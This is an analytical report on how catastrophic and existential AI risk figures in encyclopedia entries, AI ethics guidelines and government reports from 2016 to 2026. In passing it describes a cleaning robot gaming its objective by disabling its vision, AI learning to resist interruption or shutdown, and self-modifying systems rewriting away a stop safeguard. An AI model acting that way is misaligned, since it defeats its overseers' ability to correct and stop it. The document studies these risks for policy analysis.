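| Section title | "Singularity" | "Superintelligence & Existential Risk" |
| Position | Last of ten main themes | Eighth of ten, before economics and AI policy |
| When a catastrophe might happen | "30 or 300 or 3000 years" | "3 years, or in 30 or 3000" |
| Who takes part in the debate | People who expect technology to bring rapid and "broadly welcome changes" | Similar circles, but avoiding existential risk is now also "a common theme in major AI companies" |
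| Why the risk deserves discussion | Sceptics could be wrong | Sceptics could be wrong |
| Link to policy | A reference to two surveys of longer-term policy issues | None in this section or in the section on AI policy |

The new title overstates the change, because the 2020 text already had a subsection called "Existential Risk from Superintelligence", though at the end of the list. This was before the surge of public interest in 2023. The subsection explained that superintelligent systems might have preferences that conflict with human survival and the power to act on them, and it covered the problem of controlling such systems.

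The 2026 text gives the argument in more detail. It separates the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence from the claim that this would probably have terrible consequences. It supports the second claim with two ideas. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be benevolent. *Instrumental convergence* is Bostrom's point that resources help with nearly every goal.

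The objections are also more developed. In 2020 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asked whether the singularity was a myth and said that few people had examined its assumptions in detail. The newer text cites Müller and Cannon's argument that orthogonality and instrumental convergence rely on two incompatible notions of intelligence, one that includes moral understanding and one that doesn't. It also raises the problem of *fanaticism*, in which a tiny chance of an enormous future benefit or loss outweighs a moderate benefit that is almost certain. On the other side, it reports Cappelen and colleagues' view that people who dismiss the risk rely on "survival stories" just as speculative as the stories of destruction.

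The 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says the discussion "has moved to the mainstream", but also reports that some recent work on long-term risk is moving away from superintelligence and back to more general risks from AI. The entry's own position has hardly changed. Both versions leave open whether the catastrophe is likely and defend discussing it even if the probability is very low.

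The risk has had less effect on the entry's treatment of policy. The 2026 section on AI policy covers ethical principles, EU law and the international AI safety summits, but it doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, and it doesn't rely on the entry's pages on existential risk. The entry describes current policy debates as largely separate from philosophy, which may partly explain the omission.

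The comparison shows only that the change happened between the Winter 2023 edition and early 2026, and the delay may reflect the encyclopedia's revision schedule more than how quickly philosophers changed their minds. Some differences in wording mean little. For example, the 2019 draft opened by asking what risks AI involves "in the long term". The published opening dropped that phrase, but the published closing section kept it, introduced by "As we said at the outset".

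### Grading five broad texts

The table below applies the five-point scale to the two encyclopedia versions and the three reviews. These five texts cover large parts of the literature and illustrate the scale, but they are not a random sample. None is an ordinary policy article on a subject such as medical devices or welfare fraud, where "no mention" and "token mention" are probably much more common.

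| Text | Grade | Stance on the risk | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020 | Afterthought | Open | It comes last, and no recommendation depends on it. |
| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024 | One aim among several | Neutral | "Control" is one of 13 categories that the team wants policymakers to assess. |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | One aim among several | Neutral on the risk, critical of its dominance | Their main recommendation concerns how much the field should focus on it. |
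| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026 | Afterthought | Open | The argument is fuller, but the policy section would be the same without it. |
| Bareis and colleagues, 2026 | Core aim | Dismissive | The whole paper examines the case for the risk. |

Two of these grades are debatable. The 2026 encyclopedia entry has a full section on the risk, and an encyclopedia has less reason than a policy paper to make recommendations. A reader who judged only the space and quality of argument would grade it higher. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recommend a broader idea of AI safety in response to the attention existential risk receives, rather than to the risk itself. A strict reader could call their treatment of the risk an afterthought, even though the first sentence of their abstract mentions it.

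Prominence and stance diverge most in the last row, where the text that focuses most on existential risk argues that policymakers should pay it less attention.

### Motives that authors leave unstated

Some authors may be worried about catastrophe without saying so. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) point out that researchers often present work relevant to existential safety in terms of everyday applications. For example, a study of how people can interrupt a machine could help a factory today and the operators of a far more capable system later.

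Two papers could present the same method for stopping a warehouse robot but be classified differently because of their introductions. One that opens with workplace accidents and never mentions extinction would be classified as "no mention", while one that opens with the danger that future AI will resist being switched off might be classified as "core aim". If many authors choose the first kind of introduction, counts will understate how much concern about catastrophe has influenced research.

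Researchers have an incentive to avoid the subject of extinction because of the resistance that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe, especially if reviewers or funders regard it as science fiction. Their review excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, so it could have missed a paper that presented a useful safety technique purely as a way to improve performance.

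Conversely, authors can have an incentive to play up existential risk. Bareis and colleagues ask whether journals that compete for citations have become vulnerable to sensational claims. An author with little interest in the risk might open with a dramatic paragraph about it to attract attention, especially after the subject became fashionable. Mentions would then increase without any change in the research.

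The LessWrong team traced links to safety organisations and funders. These links offer an indirect check, but they can't establish what an individual author believes. A researcher may accept a safety grant to study an ordinary engineering problem, and someone deeply worried about extinction may work in a university department with no connection to AI safety.

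## Did the AI ethics guidelines of 2016 to 2022 mention these risks?

A few of the best-known guidelines mentioned catastrophic risks, but most studies that compared guidelines had no category for such mentions. An early comparison reported that none of 21 major guidelines discussed existential threats, although at least three of the 21 discussed AGI or existential risk. A later review of 200 guidelines found that about three focused mainly on long-term problems and about half covered both short-term and long-term ones. No available study counts how many guidelines mention human extinction or loss of control.

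### The claim that no guideline discussed existential threats

*The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a preprint by Thilo Hagendorff (2019), an ethics researcher at the University of Tübingen, compared 21 guidelines from governments, companies and research groups. Hagendorff found it most striking that none of them discussed "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats", since writers such as Bostrom had covered the subject thoroughly elsewhere.

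The journal version, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020), is milder. It adds one guideline, a report on AI's social effects, and drops the sentence about existential threats. Hagendorff still wrote that the guidelines did not discuss AGI, but he now thought the omission could be justified because the technology was "purely speculative". He saw no such justification for leaving out political abuse of AI or its hidden social and ecological harms. He also argued that guidelines could have discussed whether to prohibit some lines of research, because significant parts of the AI community considered AGI and its dangers likely.

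In both versions, Hagendorff suggested that the authors' backgrounds might explain the omission, since most of them came from computer science or its applications rather than philosophy. He added that people without technical experience in AI, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, expressed the fear of superintelligence more often, while "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI rather absurd. In the 2020 article, that remark is in tension with the concession about the AI community a few lines earlier.

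Whether the claim holds depends partly on what counts as discussing an issue. Hagendorff's main table covers 22 issues, from privacy to the protection of whistleblowers. He marked an issue as present only if a guideline explicitly discussed it in at least one paragraph. He ignored isolated mentions without explanation, unless the guideline was so short that it contained only brief mentions. Under this rule, one sentence about extinction in a 20,000-word report would not count, but the same sentence in a one-page list of principles would.

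The table has no row for AGI or existential risk, so the claim about them appears only in the text. Hagendorff stated the rule for the table and may not have used it to judge what the guidelines omit. It is still the obvious standard, because a guideline should not need a longer passage on extinction than on privacy to count as mentioning the topic.

### Three guidelines that did

Three documents in Hagendorff's own sample contradict the claim, each in a different way.

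| Document | Length in Hagendorff's count | What it contains | Does it count under his rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | 646 words | One principle on "catastrophic or existential risks" and two on self-improving AI and superintelligence | Yes, because the whole document consists of brief mentions |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | 441 words | Commitments on the safe development of AGI, but no mention of extinction | Yes for AGI, doubtful for existential threats |
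| White House report, 2016 | 22,787 words | A short discussion of general AI and superintelligence | Yes, because it runs to more than an isolated mention |

**The Asilomar AI Principles** came out of a conference held in early 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, one of the institutes concerned with catastrophic risk. The organisers reviewed reports on AI's opportunities and threats, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and tried to distil it into principles, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Most of the 23 final principles cover topics found in many other guidelines, such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity, but the last five come under the heading "Longer-term Issues".

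The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for planning and mitigation of risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", that is "commensurate with their expected impact" (Principle 21). Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. Under Principle 23, people should build superintelligence only if it serves widely shared ideals and benefits everyone, not a single country or organisation.

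These principles are single sentences, but so are most of the others. Hagendorff credited the document with 12 ethical aspects, an average of 54 words each, so he must have used his exception for very short texts. That exception should also have covered principle 21. He knew what the document contained, since he excluded a book on ethical guidelines from his sample on the grounds that it merely repeated the Asilomar principles.

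The list of signatories also weakens his explanation. The Future of Life Institute counts 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among them, so the people who signed a text on existential risk were not all outsiders. However, a signature covers all 23 principles and is weak evidence of what the signer thought of any one. Dan Weld, a professor at the University of Washington, told the institute that he was happy to endorse the principle on risks, but that he was uneasy about "an implicit premise" he saw in it, that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk.

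Principle 21 can draw such mixed support because it ties mitigation to expected impact, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A signatory who thinks extinction is impossible would conclude that it needs no mitigation, while one who sees a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people would calculate 80 million expected deaths and demand a very large effort.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported that its researchers and advisers had helped to develop and agree the Asilomar principles. The text is therefore weak evidence that ministries or companies had taken up the idea of existential risk by 2017. It does show that specialists in catastrophic risk were using the same format as everyone else. As a result, existential risk appeared alongside privacy in the principles, which were listed in the same inventories as corporate codes of ethics.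 Blue and Hogan, two Canadian academics who call for a more critical look at the principles, single them out for their many wealthy and powerful signatories.

**The OpenAI Charter** dates from the spring of 2018. Clark (2018) told Congress on 18 April that year that OpenAI had "recently published" it. The Charter mentions AGI 12 times and defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the heading "Long-term safety", OpenAI commits to the research needed to make AGI safe and worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shares its values and concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

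Hagendorff counted only four ethical aspects in the Charter, the fewest in his sample. At 441 words, it too falls under the exception for short texts, and AGI is more than an isolated mention in it. His statement that the guidelines do not discuss AGI is therefore wrong in both versions.

His original claim about existential threats is harder to test against the Charter, because the text never mentions extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. The closest it comes is a promise to avoid uses of AI or AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Readers who know Bostrom's arguments will recognise the worry behind "Long-term safety", but a search for "existential risk" would not find the document.

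The White House report needs no exception to Hagendorff's rule. It is about 35 times as long as the Asilomar Principles and discusses superintelligence in a few paragraphs, mainly to conclude that the concern should have little influence on current policy. That stance is dismissive, but the rule counts any discussion of an issue, whether or not the guideline expresses worry about it.

The Asilomar Principles best fit "one aim among several" on the five-point scale. Strictly, that grade requires an argument for the risk, which they don't offer, but they do attach a demand to it. The Charter probably belongs there too, though a strict reader could object that it never names the danger. Principle 21 doesn't say who must do the planning or how much is enough. The Charter commits OpenAI to a specific act, but it leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and no outside body could enforce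 them.

Three documents out of 21 is 14%, and the true count may be higher. The figure can't be extended to guidelines in general, because Hagendorff chose only English texts that he considered major and excluded most corporate policies and most documents with a purely national scope.

### What the review of 200 guidelines counted

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) uses a much larger sample and covers long-term risks directly. Corrêa and colleagues combined two public inventories of AI principles, of 167 and 90 documents, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more, which gave them 200 documents in five languages. The sample covers 37 countries and the years 2014 to 2022, as Lab Manager reported, but 129 of the documents date from 2017 to 2019. The results therefore mostly describe that short boom and include little from after ChatGPT's release.

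The team sorted every document into one of three groups according to the dangers that seemed to motivate it:

- **Short-term (47%).** The document focuses mainly on problems with current AI, such as discrimination, opacity, privacy and legal accountability.
- **Long-term (2%).** It focuses mainly on problems with future systems, such as misaligned AGI, superintelligence, sentient AI and existential risk.
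- **Both (52%).** It covers short-term problems and also points out medium-term or long-term effects.

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. A share that rounds to 2% of 200 documents could be three or four documents, and two other details in the article suggest it is three. The article later gives the long-term share as 1.5%, which is exactly three documents. It also links 66% of the long-term group to academic institutions and 33% to non-profit organisations, which fits a group of three but not a group of four. Groups of 94, 3 and 103 documents would produce all three published percentages.

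The team's open dataset, *Nkluge-correa/worldwide_AI-ethics* (2023), should settle the number and identify the documents, since the researchers recorded the group for each one.

The 52% covers every guideline in the mixed group, whether or not it mentions existential risk. Existential risk is only one of the examples Corrêa and colleagues give for this group. The others are interference in democratic processes, autonomous weapons, environmental sustainability, job losses and the need to update education. A national strategy that called for bias audits and for retraining lorry drivers would qualify even if it never mentioned extinction.

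The same group probably includes some of the texts that discuss existential risk most explicitly. The Asilomar Principles belong there under the written definitions, because they cover privacy as well as superintelligence, and the published percentages don't distinguish them from the strategy about lorry drivers. If the groups contain 3 and 103 documents, anywhere from a handful to 106 could discuss existential risk. The number could be even higher, because a document that focuses "mainly" on current problems may still mention extinction in passing.

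A full-text search of the mixed and short-term groups would narrow this range.

The labels also depend on judgement. Several team members classified the documents, then one person reviewed all of them, and the team settled uncertain cases together. Having one reviewer made the labels more consistent, but it also let one person's sense of where "short-term" ends shape the whole result. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories remain open to interpretation.

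Companies seem to have paid less attention to distant risks than other institutions did. They wrote 24% of all the documents but 33% of those in the short-term group. Governments wrote 24% of all the documents and 28% of those in the mixed group, a difference too small to mean much.

A guideline that did mention existential risk would seldom have obliged anyone to act on it. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the documents as soft law, meaning guidance without legal force, and only 4.5% proposed anything stricter. (A document could do both.)

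### Categories that could not register the risk

The other large comparisons counted ethical principles, so they are poorly suited to showing whether guidelines mentioned a particular danger. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 guidelines, including the Asilomar Principles, the OpenAI Charter and the White House report, and grouped their content under 11 principles. The most common was transparency, which appeared in 73 documents.

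A demand to prevent human extinction would most naturally fall under the principle of *non-maleficence*, the duty to avoid harm. This principle appeared in 60 documents and covered terms such as "safety", "harm", "precaution" and "prevention". A code of conduct for hospital software that warned against injuring patients would count towards the 60 just as the Asilomar Principles would, so the total does not show how many of the documents discussed extinction.

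One of the terms in that group is "non-subversion", which probably came from the title of Asilomar principle 17, on respecting the social and civic processes that keep a society healthy. If so, Jobin and colleagues read the Asilomar text closely enough to keep one of its more unusual terms, yet "existential risk", which appears four principles later, is not in their published list. Their 2019 introduction said that job losses, malicious use, unaccountable systems and bias had been at the forefront of recent research and media coverage. A review for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents and found growing agreement on the same five leading principles.

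Principled Artificial Intelligence, a project by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, grouped guidelines into eight themes, including "human control of technology" and "safety and security." The first theme could cover concerns about loss of control, such as a demand that people be able to shut down a superintelligent system, but it is broad enough that it could also cover a bank customer's right to have a person review a refused loan.

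All four comparisons have a category for safety or the avoidance of harm, and the results are similar.

| Comparison | Closest category | Share of guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff (2020 version) | Safety, cybersecurity | 73% |
| Jobin and colleagues | Non-maleficence | 71% |
| Fjeld and colleagues, as Corrêa and colleagues report it | Safety and security | 80% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Reliability, safety, security, trustworthiness | 78% |

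Roughly three quarters of the guidelines called for AI to be safe, but these figures don't show how many were meant to cover more than hacking, malfunctions and accidents.

In their review of 200 guidelines, Corrêa and colleagues created a separate category only for principles that appeared more than ten times. If ten guidelines had called for the prevention of human extinction, the team would have merged that demand into a broader principle or left it out. They describe their "human-centeredness/alignment" category as a catch-all for values such as freedom and privacy, so it doesn't measure interest in the alignment of advanced AI.

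### Was the omission reasonable at the time?

Hagendorff and Corrêa's team disagreed about this. Hagendorff's article appeared in February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, when it was easier to set AGI aside as speculation. Corrêa's team also called long-term risks hypothetical or, at best, uncertain, but they found the lack of attention to safety "alarming". To explain it, they suggested that the AI community might not believe in the problems, think them urgent, or know about them, or might have more pressing ones.

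The 1.5% figure doesn't establish that long-term effects received little attention, because it counts only documents that focus mainly on the long term. Another 52% combine long-term or medium-term concerns with present ones. Few organisations would write a general code of AI ethics and leave out bias and privacy, so few documents would probably focus mainly on the long term even if many authors took extinction seriously.

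The larger of the two inventories that Corrêa and colleagues used belonged to AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines the social effects of automated systems. In 2025 it addressed catastrophic risk directly in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, which still calls AGI and superintelligence hypothetical and warns that a focus on humanity's survival can seem neutral while it draws attention to "imagined catastrophes".

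## What did governments say about these risks before 2023?

Governments and parliaments raised catastrophic AI risk several times between 2016 and 2021, usually to explain why it should not yet shape policy. In 2016 the White House described a scenario of human extinction and then advised officials to focus on the problems of existing AI. A House of Lords committee reached a similar view in 2018. The clearest exception is the British government's national AI strategy of September 2021, published more than a year before ChatGPT, in which ministers called the risk from misaligned AGI serious.

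### The White House's case for waiting

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, was the Obama administration's general survey of AI. The report drew on five public workshops and covered subjects from drones and air traffic control to jobs and weapons.

The council discussed superintelligence on page 8, in the introduction. It explained the idea of an intelligence explosion and then described a "dystopian vision" in which people can no longer understand or control their machines and end up "extinct at worst". It linked this scenario to science fiction and recent statements by industry leaders, and contrasted it with a more positive view, which it attributed to many researchers, of AI systems as safe assistants and teammates.

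The council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. In its view, the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term ones.

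The second argument applies even if the fears are justified. If an agency should fix security flaws and fund safety research in either case, it can do both without first deciding whether superintelligence is dangerous. But the argument fails when the best policy depends on that answer. Suppose a company is about to switch on a system that can redesign itself. An official who believes the warnings would want to delay it, while one who thinks they are fanciful would allow it. No company was in that position in 2016, so the council's advice was reasonable if its forecast was right.

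The council also proposed a way to check the forecast. In recommendations 10 to 12, it asked one of its subcommittees to track milestones in AI and report to senior officials, the government to watch progress abroad, and industry to warn officials when a milestone was near. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of evidence that general AI might be approaching:

- One system handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person.
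- One method replaces several that engineers previously had to use for different applications.
- Researchers solve a specific technical problem, such as *transfer learning*, in which a model applies what it has learned to new tasks. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

By 2023, ordinary chatbots could translate between many languages and write poems in them. The three recommendations don't specify what officials should do after such a milestone other than report it.

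President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with *Wired*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). He thought general AI was "still a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing, and mentioned conversations with Elon Musk about superintelligent machines.

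The National Science and Technology Council cited no sources in its paragraph on extinction, but it relied on specialists in catastrophic risk when it discussed forecasting. It cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which 80% of the AI researchers who responded expected human-level AI eventually, and half put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at 50% or more. It also cited a 2015 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, and a review by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. Most of those predictions placed general AI about 20 years away, which gave the council a reason to distrust short timelines and any other confident forecast.

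The council devoted much of a page to another paper from the safety field, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops. It quoted the paper's examples of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is quicker, or disables its own vision so it can't find any mess. The council presented these examples as practical obstacles to using robots outside the laboratory, though a far more capable system that found similar loopholes in its instructions could be catastrophic.

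### A research plan that went further

The White House released the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* alongside the report. It came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates government research on computing. The plan's fourth strategy concerns the safety and security of AI systems. The last part of that strategy, "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", raises the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers.

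The planners called for four kinds of research to keep such systems safe:

- **Self-monitoring** would check whether a system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals.
- **Confinement** would stop a system from being released while people are still evaluating it.
- **Value learning** would let a system infer what its users want, so that programmers need not spell out every goal.
- **Stable values** would provably survive the system's changes to itself.

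The last item addresses a problem that ordinary software testing can't solve. Suppose engineers test a system and find that it always accepts an instruction to stop. If the system later rewrites the relevant code, that test no longer applies. The engineers would need either a proof that no rewrite could remove the safeguard or a way to inspect every new version.

The passage never mentions extinction or catastrophe. The planners came closest in a footnote to the strategy's introduction, where they cited Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk." A search for "existential risk" could therefore miss one of the most specific government responses of the period.

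The two American documents are compatible, because the council had recommended research on long-term challenges while saying they should not guide current policy. The research plan treats the subject as more of a practical matter than the better-known report does, listing the control of self-modifying systems as a normal research problem alongside explainability and cyberattacks. The passage does not assign the work to an agency or set a budget, so it is evidence that officials considered the work worth funding, but not that they funded it.

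### Two British inquiries

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the date on the White House report. The MPs noted continuing debate over when general AI might arrive, or whether it was possible. They quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake ever". They didn't explain what the danger was or say whether they agreed.

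The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had heard from specialists in catastrophic risk, so it had the opportunity to go further. The record of its first hearing, *Oral evidence* (2016), lists joint written evidence from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute also answered questions in person.

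In its chapter on ethics and law, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited Cotton-Barratt on the difficulty of explaining how a computer had beaten a champion at the board game Go, on the privacy of medical data, and on who should help design rules for AI. It cited the institutes' joint submission for the idea of a commission modelled on Mary Warnock's 1980s inquiry into the ethics of IVF. The word "existential" appears in the chapter only in the name of the Cambridge centre, which is the only reason a keyword search for "existential risk" would match the report.

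The committee did recommend a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The institutes can't take sole credit, since the innovation foundation Nesta had proposed a similar body. The commission would have set out principles for AI and advised the government on any regulation needed on "limits to its progression". The MPs didn't explain that phrase, which on its own could mean a cap on how capable AI may become, and they thought it too soon for regulation across the whole sector. They listed testing, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as issues for attention.

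One passage does deal with a problem central to loss of control. The MPs mentioned reports that Google DeepMind and Oxford academics were working on a "kill switch" that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid interruption. Bostrom's paperclip system would resist such interruptions. The committee cited the kill switch research as an example of progress in checking that software behaves as intended, and did not connect it to Hawking's warning.

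Eighteen months later, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was more openly sceptical in *AI in the UK* (2018). The committee wrote in its summary that it had discussed "superintelligent machines which far surpass our own cognitive abilities", but that many current hopes and fears were "out of kilter with reality". It judged the real risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The summary covers biased data, the market power of large technology companies, lost jobs, legal liability and malicious use.

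The peers also proposed five principles for an ethical code. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018), the main recommendation was that nobody should ever give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". The blog presented the code as a way to reduce the risks of AI surpassing human intelligence. That reading is hard to reconcile with the committee's summary, which treats superintelligence as a distraction. The principle applies equally to systems that need not be cleverer than a person, such as an autonomous weapon or a fraudulent chatbot.

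The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence ended the summary of its report by proposing a global summit to agree norms for the design, development and regulation of AI. The committee wanted Britain to "lead by example" and did not base the proposal on a danger to humanity, so its reasons differed from those behind later summits on AI safety.

Researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had also contributed to this inquiry. Beard's *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) began with the benefits of AI and argued that their distribution should be one of the committee's main concerns. ÓhÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the review of predictions cited by the White House, helped with the submission. In a footnote about personalised scam emails, the peers cited a report by the Cambridge centre, the Future of Humanity Institute,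 OpenAI and others on malicious uses of AI. As in the Commons, the committee drew on these institutes for help with a present or near-term problem.

Simon Beard, that submission's lead author, later appeared before another Lords committee, the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, in a session on risks from technology. By then, Parliament was hearing from the same specialists in an inquiry into national risks, including extreme events.

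### European texts that became milder

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots. Members adopted it by a wide margin in February 2017, according to the Parliament's official summary of the same name.

An earlier version of the resolution contained one of the starkest official warnings of the period. In a recital, an introductory clause giving reasons for the resolution, the European Parliament's drafters wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. They warned that without preparation, humanity might lose control of its own creation and perhaps the ability "to ensure the survival of the species". Members removed the references to control and survival from the adopted text, keeping only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term.

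Both versions rate as token mentions on the five-point scale because the single recital in each leads to no recommendation about superintelligence. The scale does not capture the most interesting change, from a warning about human survival to a neutral remark about future technology. Quotations of the stronger wording need care because Parliament did not adopt it.

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed, also gave longer-term concerns less prominence in the final version than in the draft. The December 2018 draft included them among the critical issues raised by AI, and gave self-improving AGI as one example of a development that might be very unlikely but could do great harm. The final version of April 2019 moved AGI and superintelligence to a footnote and added that many people considered such concerns unrealistic,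 but kept a call to reassess the subject regularly.

A large parliament or a mixed group of experts has to agree on a text, and a speculative sentence is easy to drop when few members want to defend it. The final wording therefore shows what a majority could accept, which may be less than some drafters believed. These revisions don't show that the people involved came to think the danger was smaller.

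### Beijing in 2019 and London in 2021

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, issued the *Beijing AI Principles* with Chinese universities and companies in May 2019. Like the Asilomar Principles, the document devotes only a few lines to AGI and superintelligence, but its last principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on their potential risks. Because the document is not a law or a government strategy, it is weaker evidence of official policy than the American and British texts.

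The UK's *National AI Strategy* is a ten-year plan for investment, wider use of AI, and governance. In its governance section, the government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It also planned to work with national security officials, the defence sector and leading researchers to find out how the public sector could reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

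This strategy came only three years after the Lords report and takes almost the opposite position on superintelligence. However, the report came from a parliamentary committee and the strategy from ministers and civil servants, so the contrast may reflect different authors as much as a change of mind. The strategy does show that a major government had accepted that the risk was a matter for policy before ChatGPT made advanced AI a popular subject.

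### How prominent was the risk?

The grades below use the same scale as before. Each grade covers only the passages described above and could be higher if the document discusses the subject at more length elsewhere.

| Year | Document | Grade | Stance | Linked recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | White House report, National Science and Technology Council | Afterthought | Dismissive as a guide to current policy | Monitor milestones towards general AI |
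| 2016 | US research plan, NITRD | One aim among several | Treats self-improving AI as possible | Research on monitoring, confinement and values |
| 2016 | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee report | Token mention | Open | None made explicit |
| 2017 | European Parliament resolution, as adopted | Token mention | Neutral | None |
| 2018 | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence report | Token mention | Dismissive | None |
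| 2019 | EU expert group's guidelines, final version | Afterthought | Open, with doubts | Reassess the subject regularly |
| 2019 | *Beijing AI Principles* | One aim among several | Treats the risk as worth studying | Research on risks from AGI and superintelligence |
| 2021 | UK *National AI Strategy* | One aim among several | Accepts the risk as serious | Work with security officials and researchers on catastrophic risks |

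The White House report is the hardest to grade. It assessed the risk and recommended monitoring milestones that include signs of general AI, which could justify "one aim among several". But it defended monitoring by pointing to the effects of AI as a whole, and it argued that policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, so "afterthought" fits better.

A strict reader could reasonably deny that the research plan discusses catastrophic risk, because it never names the harm that self-modifying systems might do. But the plan also requests research on confining such systems before their release, which makes little sense without a concern that they might do damage outside.

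All eight documents refer in some way to general AI, superintelligence or self-improving systems, so they show how officials handled the subject when it came up, but not how often it came up. The table includes no document graded "no mention", as a national strategy devoted entirely to skills and investment would be.

The recommendations were also modest. Each of the three documents graded "one aim among several" recommended research or further work to identify what governments could do. None required a company to test a model for dangerous behaviour, report an incident or delay a release because of catastrophic risk.

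## How did official statements and reports change from 2023 onward?

Governments began to describe catastrophic AI risk in joint statements in 2023, but had largely stopped by early 2025. The summit declarations from Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) don't mention catastrophe or loss of control. Two international expert reports and a Chinese policy framework still covered the subject, and governments returned to it in joint statements in the autumn of 2026, usually calling it "loss of control". Officials have mentioned human extinction much less often. The president of the European Commission quoted a warning about it in 2023, but none of the summit declarations mentions it.

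### From "extinction" to "severe risks"

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) told the European Parliament not to underestimate AI's "very real threats". She then read out a one-sentence public warning, signed by hundreds of AI developers and academics, that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, so the time left to guide it was shrinking.

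Her proposals had little to do with extinction. She urged Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had drafted more than two years earlier. She offered start-ups time on European supercomputers and asked companies to follow the Act's principles before it took effect. She also wanted a global panel of experts on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. Only the panel might be a response to the warning, and its remit would have been far wider. On the five-point scale, the speech is a token mention with an endorsing stance, though a generous reader could grade it higher because of the panel.

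Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as a sign that catastrophic narratives are already "materializing in policy decisions". The speech is weak evidence for that, because its main policy predated the warning. It does show that the head of a major institution thought she could quote a sentence about extinction to a parliament without embarrassment. Six years earlier, members of the same parliament had removed a reference to the survival of the species from their resolution on robotics.

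Seven weeks after the speech, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which opens with the benefits of AI and then turns to present harms. It calls fairness, bias, privacy and several related issues "critically important". It does not discuss frontier AI until its fourth paragraph, where the governments see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

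The 2023 Bletchley Declaration gave two possible causes of substantial risk from the most capable AI models. These were misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something its makers did not want. The declaration attributed both partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do. It listed cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that amplifies disinformation as the areas of greatest concern.

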